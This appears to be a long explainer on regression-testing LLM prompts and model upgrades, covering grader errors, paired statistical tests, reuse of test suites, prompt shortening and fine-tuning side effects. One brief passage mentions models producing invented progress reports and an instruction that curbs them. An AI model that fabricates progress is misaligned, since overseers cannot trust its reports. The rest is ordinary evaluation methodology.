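A grader can also reject good answers or accept bad ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% without any change to the model. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) explains the increase.

Most of the increase came from replacing the benchmark's standard *scaffold*, the software that lets the model use files and tools, with Claude Code, which raised the score from 42% to 78%. The rest came from correcting the grades on eight tasks and removing one that had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online. Some graders had rejected answers over tiny rounding differences. Anthropic describes one that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991….

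CORE-Bench's accepted ranges came from three manual runs of each task, so the errors weren't simply due to carelessness. When the benchmark was created, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to expose the problems. Later agents found unexpected but valid methods. A prompt edit could cause a similar problem for the shop. If it makes the assistant write "sixty dollars" instead of "$60", a grader that searches for the number will report a regression that no customer would notice.

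Wrongly passing a bad response is more dangerous than wrongly failing a good one, because it hides regressions. Kapoor mentions that TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successful. A developer who reads only the failed cases would miss this error, so it is worth reading some of the passes too.

Graders built on older models were often poor. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced EvalGen, a tool that used GPT-4 to write graders and then chose those that best matched a person's judgements. For 100 product descriptions, the chosen graders caught 73% of the bad ones but rejected 39% of the good ones. For 84 summaries of medical calls, they caught only a third of the bad ones and rejected 10% of the good ones.

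Newer models seem to do better. In Lin and colleagues' tests on the faulty airline agents, GPT-6 Luna graded the conversations and was inconclusive in 25 of them. In the rest, it caught 38 of the 41 cases where the agent had broken the original policy, and it raised no false alarms. Another model supplied the answers used to check these verdicts, although a human expert confirmed 37 of the 38 detected faults.

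### When the standard changes

Even a perfect grader can only apply the criteria it has, and people often change their criteria after reading more outputs. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen to write checks for a task that involved finding the names of well-known people and things in tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. Some went back and changed earlier grades. One person who started by grading noticed rules that weren't in the prompt.

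This is a small study of people using an unfamiliar tool, but it casts doubt on whether a team can write a complete suite before seeing any answers. The shop's managers might approve a brief apology in principle, then find after reading 20 replies that it sounds cold when a wedding present has arrived broken.

If a developer changes the grading criterion, they have to regrade both the old and new prompts' outputs using the new criterion. Otherwise a reply that passed last month and fails today may look like a regression when only the criterion has changed. Recording why a test's expected answer changed also helps prevent another developer from restoring the old answer later.

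### Do suites reduce regressions?

Most of the support for evaluation suites comes from practitioners' experience. Anthropic says that teams without them get stuck in a cycle of fixes and new failures, and that teams which invest early develop faster. Mullen and Gunderman recommend small behavioural tests for much the same reason. Neither account gives the number of regressions before and after a team adopted a suite. No published trial seems to have given a suite to some developers but not others and counted the regressions in each group.

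Lee and Kahng's study is probably the closest. Sixteen students wrote prompts for moderating online comments, once with the full tool and once with a simpler version in which they had to think of their own test cases. They had up to ten minutes each time. Afterwards, they labelled 20 new comments, and the researchers measured how well the model's decisions matched those labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of problematic comments caught with the share of flagged comments that really were problematic. The average score was 0.69 with the full tool and 0.56 with the simpler one, a statistically significant difference.

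The students collected about 14 test cases with the full tool and 8 with the other version. But the full tool also suggested changes to the prompt, so the larger suite may not explain the difference in results. Both versions let students save and rerun tests, and the researchers didn't count how many correct decisions each edit broke.

In a separate simulation, a program played the moderator. One revision based only on a failed case raised accuracy on new comments from 40.3% to 42.8%. When the revision also used an explanation and similar cases, accuracy rose to 50.2%. This suggests that an explanation and similar cases together help a fix generalise.

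Systems that edit their own instructions provide stronger evidence, because researchers can change only the rule for accepting edits. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work with electronic health records. Its program runs both the current instructions and each proposed edit on up to 36 earlier cases, half of which had failed and half of which had passed. It accepts an edit only if the edit produces a net improvement and no more failures among the previously passing cases than the current instructions do.

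With gpt-oss-120b, accuracy on new test cases rose from 40.6% without added instructions to 88.8%. Versions without the acceptance check reached only 63.5% and 40.1%. When the program tested edits only on cases that had failed before, accuracy was 80.2%, so most of the benefit came from testing whether the fixes worked. Checking for regressions seems to have added another 8 or 9 points, but accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

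The check offered less protection on unfamiliar kinds of task. When Moll and colleagues added it to five other self-improvement methods, all five improved on familiar tasks but none improved on unfamiliar ones. With GRASP itself, three of the five models scored lower on one benchmark's unfamiliar tasks than they had without any added instructions. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 83.6% to 67.0%, though its results varied widely between runs.

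Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *SAGE* that how developers read a suite's results also matters. They used the same program to propose edits to an agent's instructions and compared two rules for accepting them. The usual rule accepted any edit that raised the overall score. With DeepSeek V4, edits accepted this way broke 36.5% of the previously solved cases on a mathematics benchmark and 42.8% on a set of office tasks. SAGE's rule compared results before and after each edit case by case, limited the number of broken cases and required statistical evidence of an improvement. Edits accepted under this rule broke no solved cases on either benchmark. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, SAGE broke fewer solved cases than the usual rule in 19 and tied in the other.

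A rule could achieve this by rejecting every edit, but SAGE also had the highest final score in all 20 combinations. Some of the gains may be imprecise. On the mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 34.15% to 48.78%, which matches an increase from 14 to 20 correct answers out of 41.

Such checks don't always help. In Han and Kim's experiment, a strict check rejected every improved prompt for one of the two datasets. *Trace2Policy* (2026) tested a regression check in a system that makes decisions about waybills, the documents that accompany shipments. The check didn't change how often the system chose the right action, but it lowered the system's accuracy on categories by about 5 points, so the team switched it off. Yet when the team redesigned the rules without measuring the effect on a fixed benchmark, the new version did 9 to 11 points worse. A benchmark run would have revealed that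 loss before the team adopted the redesign, even if letting a check automatically reject small edits wasn't worthwhile.

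## How can a real regression be told from chance?

A rule that limits the number of broken cases will also count some that changed only by chance. If each of 200 cases passes 90% of the time with either prompt, one run of each prompt would give different results on about 36 cases (18%). On average, half of these would look like fixes and half like breaks, even though the edit had no effect. A net gain or loss of 8 cases or more, like the shop's gain from 160 to 168, would occur about one time in five.

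Reliable cases produce much less noise. If each of the 200 cases passed 99% of the time, only about 4 results would change between runs. This is another reason to keep regression tests apart from harder cases.

### How much identical runs differ

The largest measurements of run-to-run variation come from coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reliably shrink this gap.

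Agents vary this much because a small early difference can change the rest of the run. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

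Scores on tasks with a single answer tend to be steadier. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran a small Llama model on about 25,000 questions. About 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong, but overall accuracy moved by 0.02 points. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that almost 90% of results varied by less than 1 point between runs and that small benchmarks varied the most.

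The amount of variation between runs also depends on the model. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a visual counting test, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. The shop therefore can't use a figure from someone else's test, but it can measure its own variation by running the old prompt several times before changing anything.

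Some of the variation may come from the grader. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a model grader that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature zero. Grading the same saved replies twice separates the grader's variation from the assistant's.

### Testing 14 against 6

The shop's edit fixed 14 cases, broke 6 and raised the score from 80% to 84%. The simplest test treats the two scores as if they came from separate groups of 200 customers. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is then

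√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 0.038.

Dividing the 4-point gain by 3.8 points gives z ≈ 1.0. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time.

But both prompts answered the same 200 messages. A hard message lowers both scores and an easy one raises both, so much of the luck in choosing the messages cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses this as

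Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance measures how far the two sets of results rise and fall together. For the shop, comparing message by message reduces the standard error from 3.8 points to 2.2.

*McNemar's test*, which dates from 1947, makes this comparison for results that are either right or wrong. It ignores the 180 cases that didn't change. If the edit made no overall difference, each of the other 20 would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is

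p = 2 × [C(20,14) + C(20,15) + … + C(20,20)] / 2<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12,

where C(20,14) is the number of ways to choose 14 cases out of 20. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, the result is inconclusive. The 0.12 is the chance of seeing such a split if the edit made no overall difference. It isn't the chance that the edit made no difference.

Each edit in this table raises the score by the same 4 points, but the evidence for a real improvement varies greatly:

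| Fixed | Broken | p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 32 | 0.41 |

*Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026), which studies systems where a second model revises the first one's answer, reports a result much like the shop's. One version correctly answered 16 questions that the other missed, and missed 7 that the other got right. Its 4.5-point lead had a p-value of 0.095.

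*LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026), a company's account of its own experiment, compared a paired test with a simple threshold. Arnob ran one small model ten times on the same 150 maths problems without changing anything, and the scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 10 differed by at least 3 points, so treating any 3-point drop as a regression could easily have raised a false alarm. The paired test, which used the results on individual problems, flagged none of the 45 pairs.

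Paired tests can also confirm very small losses with enough data. Kübler and colleagues tested versions of Llama that store some numbers less precisely to save memory and time. Two of them each changed the result on about 9% of the questions. In one, the fixes and breaks almost balanced. In the other, accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Because both versions changed nearly the same number of answers, the loss was visible only when comparing fixes with breaks.

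### When the average is inconclusive

McNemar's test is used to check whether fixes outnumber breaks by more than chance would explain. It doesn't show whether the prompt change broke a particular case, such as the $900 sofa. All 6 breaks could be real even if p were 0.5, because 6 real fixes could offset them.

To check the sofa case, the developer can rerun it with both prompts. If it passes all five runs with the old prompt and fails all five with the new one, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two small groups, gives p ≈ 0.008. The developer should leave out the original run, since its failure is the reason the case is being checked. A partial loss takes more runs to confirm. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 95% to 60%, the developer would need roughly 25 runs with each prompt.

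How much the failure matters is separate from whether it could be due to chance. If the assistant refunds the sofa without approval in one run out of five, the shop may reject the edit without waiting for a statistically significant result.

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) compares two methods of attributing texts and shows how large the differences behind an inconclusive average can be. On one set of texts, their overall accuracies were 80.5% and 84.7% (p ≈ 0.08). But on fiction and spoken language, the differences were far too large to be chance. The method with the higher average scored 100% on fiction, where the other scored 67%, but only 50% on spoken language, where the other scored 100%.

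An inconclusive test doesn't prove that an edit is safe, because the test suite may be too small to detect the harm. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, therefore allows three verdicts. A change fails if the drop is statistically significant and large enough to matter. It passes if the drop isn't significant and the test had a good chance of detecting one that mattered. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive".

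A rough formula based on Miller's gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a net change δ:

n ≈ 7.85 × (share of cases that change) / δ².

If 10% of cases change, as in the shop's table, detecting a 4-point difference takes about 490 cases. With 200 cases, the smallest detectable difference is about 6 points.

### More runs or more cases?

The developer can reduce noise by running each case several times or by adding cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes *prediction noise*, which comes from the model varying its answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from having drawn one set of questions rather than another. Repeated runs average out only prediction noise, so reducing data noise requires more cases.

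Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two kinds of noise when models are compared on the same questions, so averaging repeated answers can help a lot. On a 164-question programming test, two models of middling ability must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if they are compared as separate samples with one answer per question. Pairing results by question or averaging repeated answers alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

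The gains from repetition eventually level off. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

To check whether specific cases still work, such as refunds above $100, the shop should run them repeatedly. To estimate how many of next week's 10,000 messages will go wrong, it also needs more cases. In either calculation, five runs of 200 cases count as 200 cases, not 1,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with five tasks run three times each. Averaging the repeats left only five paired observations, and the difference wasn't significant.

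With only one task, even a few repeats may not be enough. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

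Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour being tested. It can also turn a question the model answers correctly 60% of the time into one it always gets right, and a 40% question into one it always gets wrong. Scores then vary less between runs, but they depend more on which questions the suite contains.

Repeated runs also reveal changes in consistency. *Pass^k* is the chance that a case passes k times in a row. If a case passed c times in m runs, the usual estimate is C(c, k) / C(m, k). A case that passed 8 of 10 runs has an estimated pass^3 of 56/120, or 47%.

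Suppose the shop's old prompt always passes 160 of the 200 cases and never passes the other 40, while a new prompt passes every case 84% of the time. The average rises from 80% to 84%, but pass^3 falls from 80% to 59%. With the new prompt, every kind of customer would sometimes get a bad answer. Real systems fall between these extremes. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt and had a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^5 would have been about 0.5%, so it must have solved some tasks quite reliably.

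### Error bars for small suites

Many developers describe the uncertainty of a score with a *confidence interval*. A method for 95% intervals should produce a range that contains the true pass rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula for a pass rate p̂ on n cases is

p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ).

If an assistant passes all 20 cases in a suite, this formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 successes don't prove that it never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to the formula for this reason in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the formula for large samples. In their simulations, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases, and less often with fewer.

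They recommend either the Wilson interval, which is wider when there are few cases, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely. For 20 passes out of 20, both run from about 84% to 100%. Miller recommends the textbook formula but assumes a large number of questions. For 168 passes out of 200, the Wilson interval is 78% to 88% and the textbook one is 79% to 89%, so the choice hardly matters for the shop's full suite, but it matters much more for the 12 cases about expensive damaged items.

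All these intervals are too narrow if the cases come in related groups. If the 200 cases were 40 situations worded five ways each, and the assistant handled all five wordings alike, the suite would contain only 40 independent observations, and the true standard error would be more than twice the calculated one. Miller measured this effect on three benchmarks with grouped questions, such as several questions about the same passage. Accounting for the groups increased the standard error by 10% on one benchmark and tripled it on another. A developer who generates many near neighbours of each failure should therefore count the original situations as well as the tests.

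### Checking twenty kinds of message

An overall test can miss harm to one kind of message, but testing every kind separately raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 kinds and a significance cut-off of 0.05 for each, a harmless edit would trigger at least one alarm up to 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64.

The *Holm procedure* corrects for this. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. But the correction makes real regressions harder to detect. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) had 78 pairs of configurations to compare, so its strictest cut-off was about 0.0006, and it detected no differences within either of its two groups of similar scores.

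In the shop's table, the edit broke 5 of the 12 cases about expensive damaged items and fixed none. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.06 for that row, which isn't significant even without a correction. The row would meet the first Holm cut-off only if the edit broke at least 10 cases and fixed none. The developer can treat the row as a warning, write ten new cases of the same kind and run both prompts on them. Because the new cases test a single question chosen in advance, the result doesn't need a correction for the other 19 kinds.

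Kübler and colleagues propose another method for finding damage in one area. Their *max drop test* finds the benchmark with the most suspicious loss, then simulates coin tosses to see how often the worst of all the benchmarks would look that bad by chance. One compressed Llama model lost only 0.11 points across six benchmarks, and the overall test gave p = 0.21, but the max drop test gave p = 0.014. They also use a third test and flag a model if any of the three gives p < 0.05, which catches more kinds of damage but can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%.

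### How a suite wears out

Even a correctly calculated p-value is misleading if the developer used the same cases to choose earlier edits. For example, a developer might try ten edits that don't help customers. Each changes the result on 4 of the 200 cases, and each change is equally likely to be a fix or a break. The developer keeps an edit only if the score rises. Because of the winner's curse, each edit tried then adds 0.75 passing cases on average. After ten edits, the score has risen by 7 or 8 cases, about as much as with the shop's edit, but the assistant is no better on new messages.

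Repeating the runs wouldn't reveal the problem, because each edit might really have changed the results on those 4 cases. The only mistake is expecting the same gain on other messages.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, analyse this by counting how much information the held-out cases have revealed. If a developer receives only a yes or no after each edit, they could have arrived at no more than 2<sup>d</sup> prompts after d answers. Putting K = 2<sup>d</sup> into the earlier formula for the best of K prompts gives a guaranteed margin for the final score. With 200 cases, this margin grows from about 10 points with no answers to 16 after ten and 25 after thirty. Exact scores reveal more than a yes or no, and reading the failed replies reveals even more.

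Their *reusable holdout* limits this leak. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a prompt's scores on the development set and the held-out set. If the scores are close, it confirms only that, and the developer learns almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ too much, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the developer doesn't overfit too often. But this growth rate doesn't guarantee the shop any particular number of uses from 200 cases.

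*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar method for machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit entries and see their scores on a public ranking. The method shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the best score so far is 80%. Prompts that scored 78%, 82% and 84% would all be shown as 80%. A prompt that scored 86% would be shown as 85%, because the method also rounds scores. None of the ten useless edits could gain more than 2 points by itself, so the developer would never find out which ones had been lucky.

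Reusing a test set doesn't always make its scores much less reliable. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to real entries from a Kaggle competition, its ranking was very close to the ordinary one because little overfitting had occurred. The Ladder protects against the worst case, including teams that deliberately exploit the scores.

With both methods, the developer also can't see which cases failed or why, and debugging requires that information. In practice, the developer can read any failure in the development set but get only a pass or fail from the held-out set for each proposed edit. A final set of perhaps another 200 cases isn't used until a major release. If a failure there leads to another edit, the next release needs a new final set.

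New cases should come from recent conversations. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, agents tuned their programs on flights from 2005 and 2006, and the researchers scored the programs on a million unseen flights from 2006. On flights from 2007, the same programs kept only a third of the gain they had shown on the 2006 flights.

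## Do newer models, shorter prompts or retraining remove the problem?

Keeping a test suite useful takes continual work, so developers have good reason to hope that a better model will let them delete the instructions that cause trouble. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

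### Rules that a better model doesn't need

The old prompt told the model to write no comments in code by default and to keep any comment to one short line. This was wrong when users wanted more documentation or when very complex code needed a longer explanation. Anthropic accepted those errors because, without the rule, older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt tells the model to make its code read like the surrounding code and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

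*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, includes a similar case. The prompt previously told the model to always verify changes to the visible part of an app. Wu said the team had found instructions that were right about 90% of the time and wrong the rest. Someone who wants one phrase replaced quickly may not want the model to start the whole app and check it. The new wording asks for this check after "larger changes", but Wu immediately criticised that too, because it doesn't define a large change and small ones may also need checking.

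The same rule can help one model and hurt another, because it helps only while it is right more often than the model's own judgement. Suppose that always verifying is right for 90% of requests. An older model that decides correctly 60% of the time without the rule would gain 30 percentage points by following it, but a newer model that decides correctly 97% of the time would lose 7.

This argument doesn't apply to rules that contain information the model can't work out. However capable the online shop's assistant becomes, it can't deduce that the managers want to approve refunds above $100 rather than above $150. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends shorter prompts but advises developers to keep stating hard constraints and approval boundaries. Anthropic suggests that project instruction files leave out the obvious and focus on unexpected features of the code.

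Weaker models also still need many of the old rules. Wu told Willison that only the most advanced models get the short prompt, while older ones keep the full version. A company that uses a cheap model for simple messages and a strong one for difficult ones may therefore need two prompts, each with its own tests.

### How good is the evidence for shorter prompts?

"No measurable loss" depends on what Anthropic measured and how precisely, but the company doesn't name the evaluations or give the number of tasks. If a new prompt changed the result on 10% of tasks, a team would need about 2,000 tasks, by the rough formula for paired tests, to have an 80% chance of detecting a net loss of 2 percentage points.

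Coding evaluations may also miss behaviour that matters to users. Wu said people dislike it when Claude Code tells them to go to sleep, or stops after two of a task's five parts to ask whether to continue. The team is building tests for such behaviour, but Wu said the team doesn't have "complete confidence" that a change to the prompt improves the product. The word limits Anthropic added in April also passed its first tests.

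Anthropic moved its instructions for code review and verification from the system prompt into *skills*, which are files of instructions that the model can open when it needs them. It also moved some guidance on tools into the tools' own descriptions. The system prompt is much shorter, but a session that uses those skills and tools may not have 80% fewer instructions.

In a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, OpenAI found that trimming system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced the number of tokens by 41–66%. It doesn't specify whether the 10–15% means percentage points or a share of the old score. It describes both ranges as directional and tells developers to test the change on their own tasks.

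Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* describes how the cloud company removed about 80% of the system prompt from its own code review agent. Upsun saw no change in quality on its suite of 25 handwritten cases, and the cost of running the suite fell from about $20 to $7. The main comparisons used Opus 5 both before and after, so a stronger model doesn't explain these results. But Upsun also replaced four specialised reviewers with one, so the savings don't come from the shorter prompt alone.

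The short prompt initially failed some cases that the old one had passed. Upsun concluded that five of these failures were false alarms, because the old prompt had passed those cases only because it contained a phrase that matched them. Months of fixing individual test failures had overfitted the old prompt to the test suite. Upsun removed the five cases before trusting the score.

That may have been the right decision, but a team that wants to keep a new prompt has a motive to find fault with the tests that prompt fails. It would be safer to have someone judge those five cases without knowing which prompt produced which review, or to write new cases of the same kind. The suite is also small, with only 25 cases. If a fault spoils 5% of code reviews, a random sample of that size would have a 28% chance of including none of the affected ones.

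Upsun's other example shows more clearly why deleting a rule can fix a product. Its performance agent found a problem in a customer's software but didn't report it, because of a narrow rule that somebody had added for an unrelated case and never removed. When the team asked a model to make part of a prompt shorter and more general, the model usually added another special case instead.

### When the model changes underneath the prompt

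A new model can make old prompt rules unnecessary, but it can also fail on cases that the old model got right. Ma, Yang and Kästner studied this problem in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2024), using prompts for detecting toxic comments. They argued that developers need new ways to test for regressions when a provider updates its model.

Yang and colleagues later measured the effect with their lists of requirements. They compared the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o to represent updates that a developer might not notice. They also compared the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 to represent a deliberate change of model. For each update, they calculated how compliance with each requirement changed under each prompt.

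After model updates, compliance improved or changed by less than 1% in most combinations, but it got worse in 22.9%. When the prompt didn't state a requirement, an update lowered compliance by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable answers and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

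Some of the smaller losses may be noise. The researchers sampled 200 inputs for each task and set aside half for testing, so one different answer changes the pass rate by a percentage point. Noise is a much less likely explanation for the large losses. If both models had a true pass rate of 50% and each gave 100 independent answers, a drop of 20 points or more would happen by chance only about once in 400 comparisons.

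One risk of a shorter prompt is that it relies on defaults that the next update may change. If the shop leaves out "state the amount of the refund" because the current assistant does it anyway, the shop still has to keep the test for the amount in its suite.

The models in that study are now old, but providers' advice on newer ones describes the same kind of problem. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that the model works well with prompts written for Opus 4.8, then lists instructions that developers should remove or reconsider. OpenAI gives similar warnings for GPT-5.6 and, in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, for GPT-6 Astra:

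| Instruction in the prompt or a skill | Model | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add a final verification step | Claude Opus 5 | Wasteful extra checking |
| Report only serious bugs | Claude Opus 5 | Fewer bugs reported |
| "Be concise" | GPT-5.6 | Answers that are too brief |
| "Ask first", stated repeatedly | GPT-5.6 | Needless requests for approval |
| Unclear or conflicting guidance | GPT-6 Astra | Work that stops early |

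These warnings reflect the companies' experience with their own models, but the companies don't report how often each problem occurs. The warnings are therefore better used as a list of things to test than as instructions to delete.

Some of these effects occur because newer models follow instructions more closely. If an older code-review model reported moderate bugs despite being told to be conservative, the developer may never have noticed that the instruction was too strict. A newer model that follows it literally will leave those bugs out. Anthropic recommends asking Opus 5 to report everything and filtering the results in a separate step.

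Other effects come from changes in default behavior, which differ between models. GPT-5.6 writes less by default than GPT-5.5, while Opus 5 writes more than earlier Opus models. Opus 5 also readily delegates parts of a job to *subagents*, other model instances that work on a smaller task, so Anthropic suggests an instruction to limit delegation. GPT-6 Astra may delegate too little, so OpenAI suggests an instruction to encourage it.

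Even two Claude models from the same generation can need different instructions. Anthropic tells developers not to have Opus 5 use subagents to check its work, but its *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling Fable 5 to do so at regular intervals on long jobs. A developer who moves a prompt between these models may therefore have to reverse an instruction, not just shorten it.

The newest models also still benefit from some added instructions. The Fable 5 guide contains more than a dozen sample instructions for particular habits. One is for the model to check every claim about its progress against its tool results. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated invented progress reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Claude Code adds an instruction about delegation when it uses its standard system prompt with Opus 5.

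The system prompt for Claude's chat app, which is different from Claude Code's, has had some rules shortened and others expanded or added. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares a leaked copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt with the version for Fable 5. The newer prompt replaces a long passage on how many searches to make with a sentence asking for only as many as the answer needs. But it expands a rule about financial details to include exceptions for rent, bills and savings goals, and adds a rule telling Claude to avoid words such as "honestly".

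A change in the 5.1 prompt may have corrected a side effect of the Fable 5 prompt, which strongly discouraged bullet points without explaining why. Breunig thinks that instruction contributed to a style that crammed short, list-like points into dense paragraphs. The 5.1 prompt allowed lists when they help with clarity and explained that formatting can seem out of place in a personal conversation. Breunig is interpreting the change in wording and did not test what caused the style.

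The current preference for short prompts may not be permanent either. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar says that prompts for early models were short with many examples, then grew longer as models understood them better, and are now shorter again.

### Separating the upgrade from the edit

If the shop changes its model and shortens its prompt at the same time, one before-and-after score can't show which change helped. The developer can find out by testing all four combinations. These scores are invented:

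| | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 84% | 70% |
| **New model** | 86% | 90% |

Moving from the old model with the long prompt to the new model with the short one adds 6 points, 2 from changing the model and 4 from then shortening the prompt. The same cut would lower the old model's score by 14 points, so a team that has to return to the old model must also restore the long prompt. The switch back can be automatic. Anthropic, for example, tells developers how to set up automatic fallback to Opus 4.8 for requests that Fable 5 declines. Developers then need to test both models with the prompts they will receive.

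OpenAI advises shortening a prompt by starting from a version that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same tests. The effect of a deletion can depend on what has already been removed. Suppose the shop's prompt states the $100 limit twice. Deleting either statement alone changes nothing, but deleting both breaks the sofa case. A developer who tests each deletion against the original prompt would conclude that both are safe, but would find the problem by testing each deletion on top of the earlier ones.

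Wu said that before replacing a model, the Claude Code team runs its whole set of evaluations to confirm that, for example, Fable is "strictly better" than Opus 4.8. If "strictly better" means a higher total score, the new model could still fail tasks that the old one solved. The case-by-case comparison for prompt edits works equally well for a change of model.

### Does retraining make a more local correction?

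The developer might instead *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters and adds no text to the prompt, so the correction doesn't compete with other instructions for the model's attention. Training examples can also show where a rule stops applying. But the model uses the same parameters for other answers, so the correction may change those too.

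A very small model makes this easy to see. Suppose the log-odds of giving a refund are

b + w<sub>d</sub>d + w<sub>e</sub>e,

where d is 1 if the item arrived damaged and 0 otherwise, and e is 1 if the refund is above $100 and 0 otherwise. Training sets the three parameters b, w<sub>d</sub> and w<sub>e</sub>. For the smashed $60 lamp, d = 1 and e = 0, so a training step that makes this refund more likely raises b and w<sub>d</sub> by equal amounts. If each rises by 0.75, the three kinds of case change like this:

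| Case | Change in log-odds | Odds of a refund multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| $60 lamp, damaged | +1.5 | 4.5 |
| $900 sofa, damaged | +1.5 | 4.5 |
| $60 vase, undamaged | +0.75 | 2.1 |

Training on the lamp alone increases the chance of a refund for the sofa as much as for the lamp, and it also makes a refund more likely for the undamaged vase. If the developer adds the sofa to the training examples with "pass to a colleague" as the right answer, w<sub>e</sub> can fall until the model treats the two damaged items differently. But a refund for the vase will still become more likely, because both training examples are damaged, so b and w<sub>d</sub> keep moving together. To separate them, the developer also has to include an undamaged item.

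Large models have billions of parameters and can make much finer distinctions, but the same principle applies. For a small training step of size η on one example, the log-probability of another answer changes by approximately

η g<sub>1</sub> · g<sub>2</sub>.

Here g<sub>1</sub> lists how strongly each parameter affects the log-probability of the answer in the training example, and g<sub>2</sub> does the same for the other answer. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives their dot product. The training step makes the other answer more likely if this product is positive, less likely if it is negative, and no more or less likely if it is zero. Fine-tuning is local only when these products are close to zero for everything that should stay the same.

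Zheng and colleagues trained a safety prompt that moved harmful and harmless questions in opposite directions. Their result shows the advantage of training on examples of both kinds, although they did not change the model's own parameters.

Correcting one fault in an image classifier can make another worse. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Zhiheng Li, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues (2023) used pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object gave misleading clues to the type of car. Training methods that reduced a classifier's reliance on one clue often increased its reliance on the other. The experiment didn't involve language models, but it shows that this pattern can occur without written instructions.

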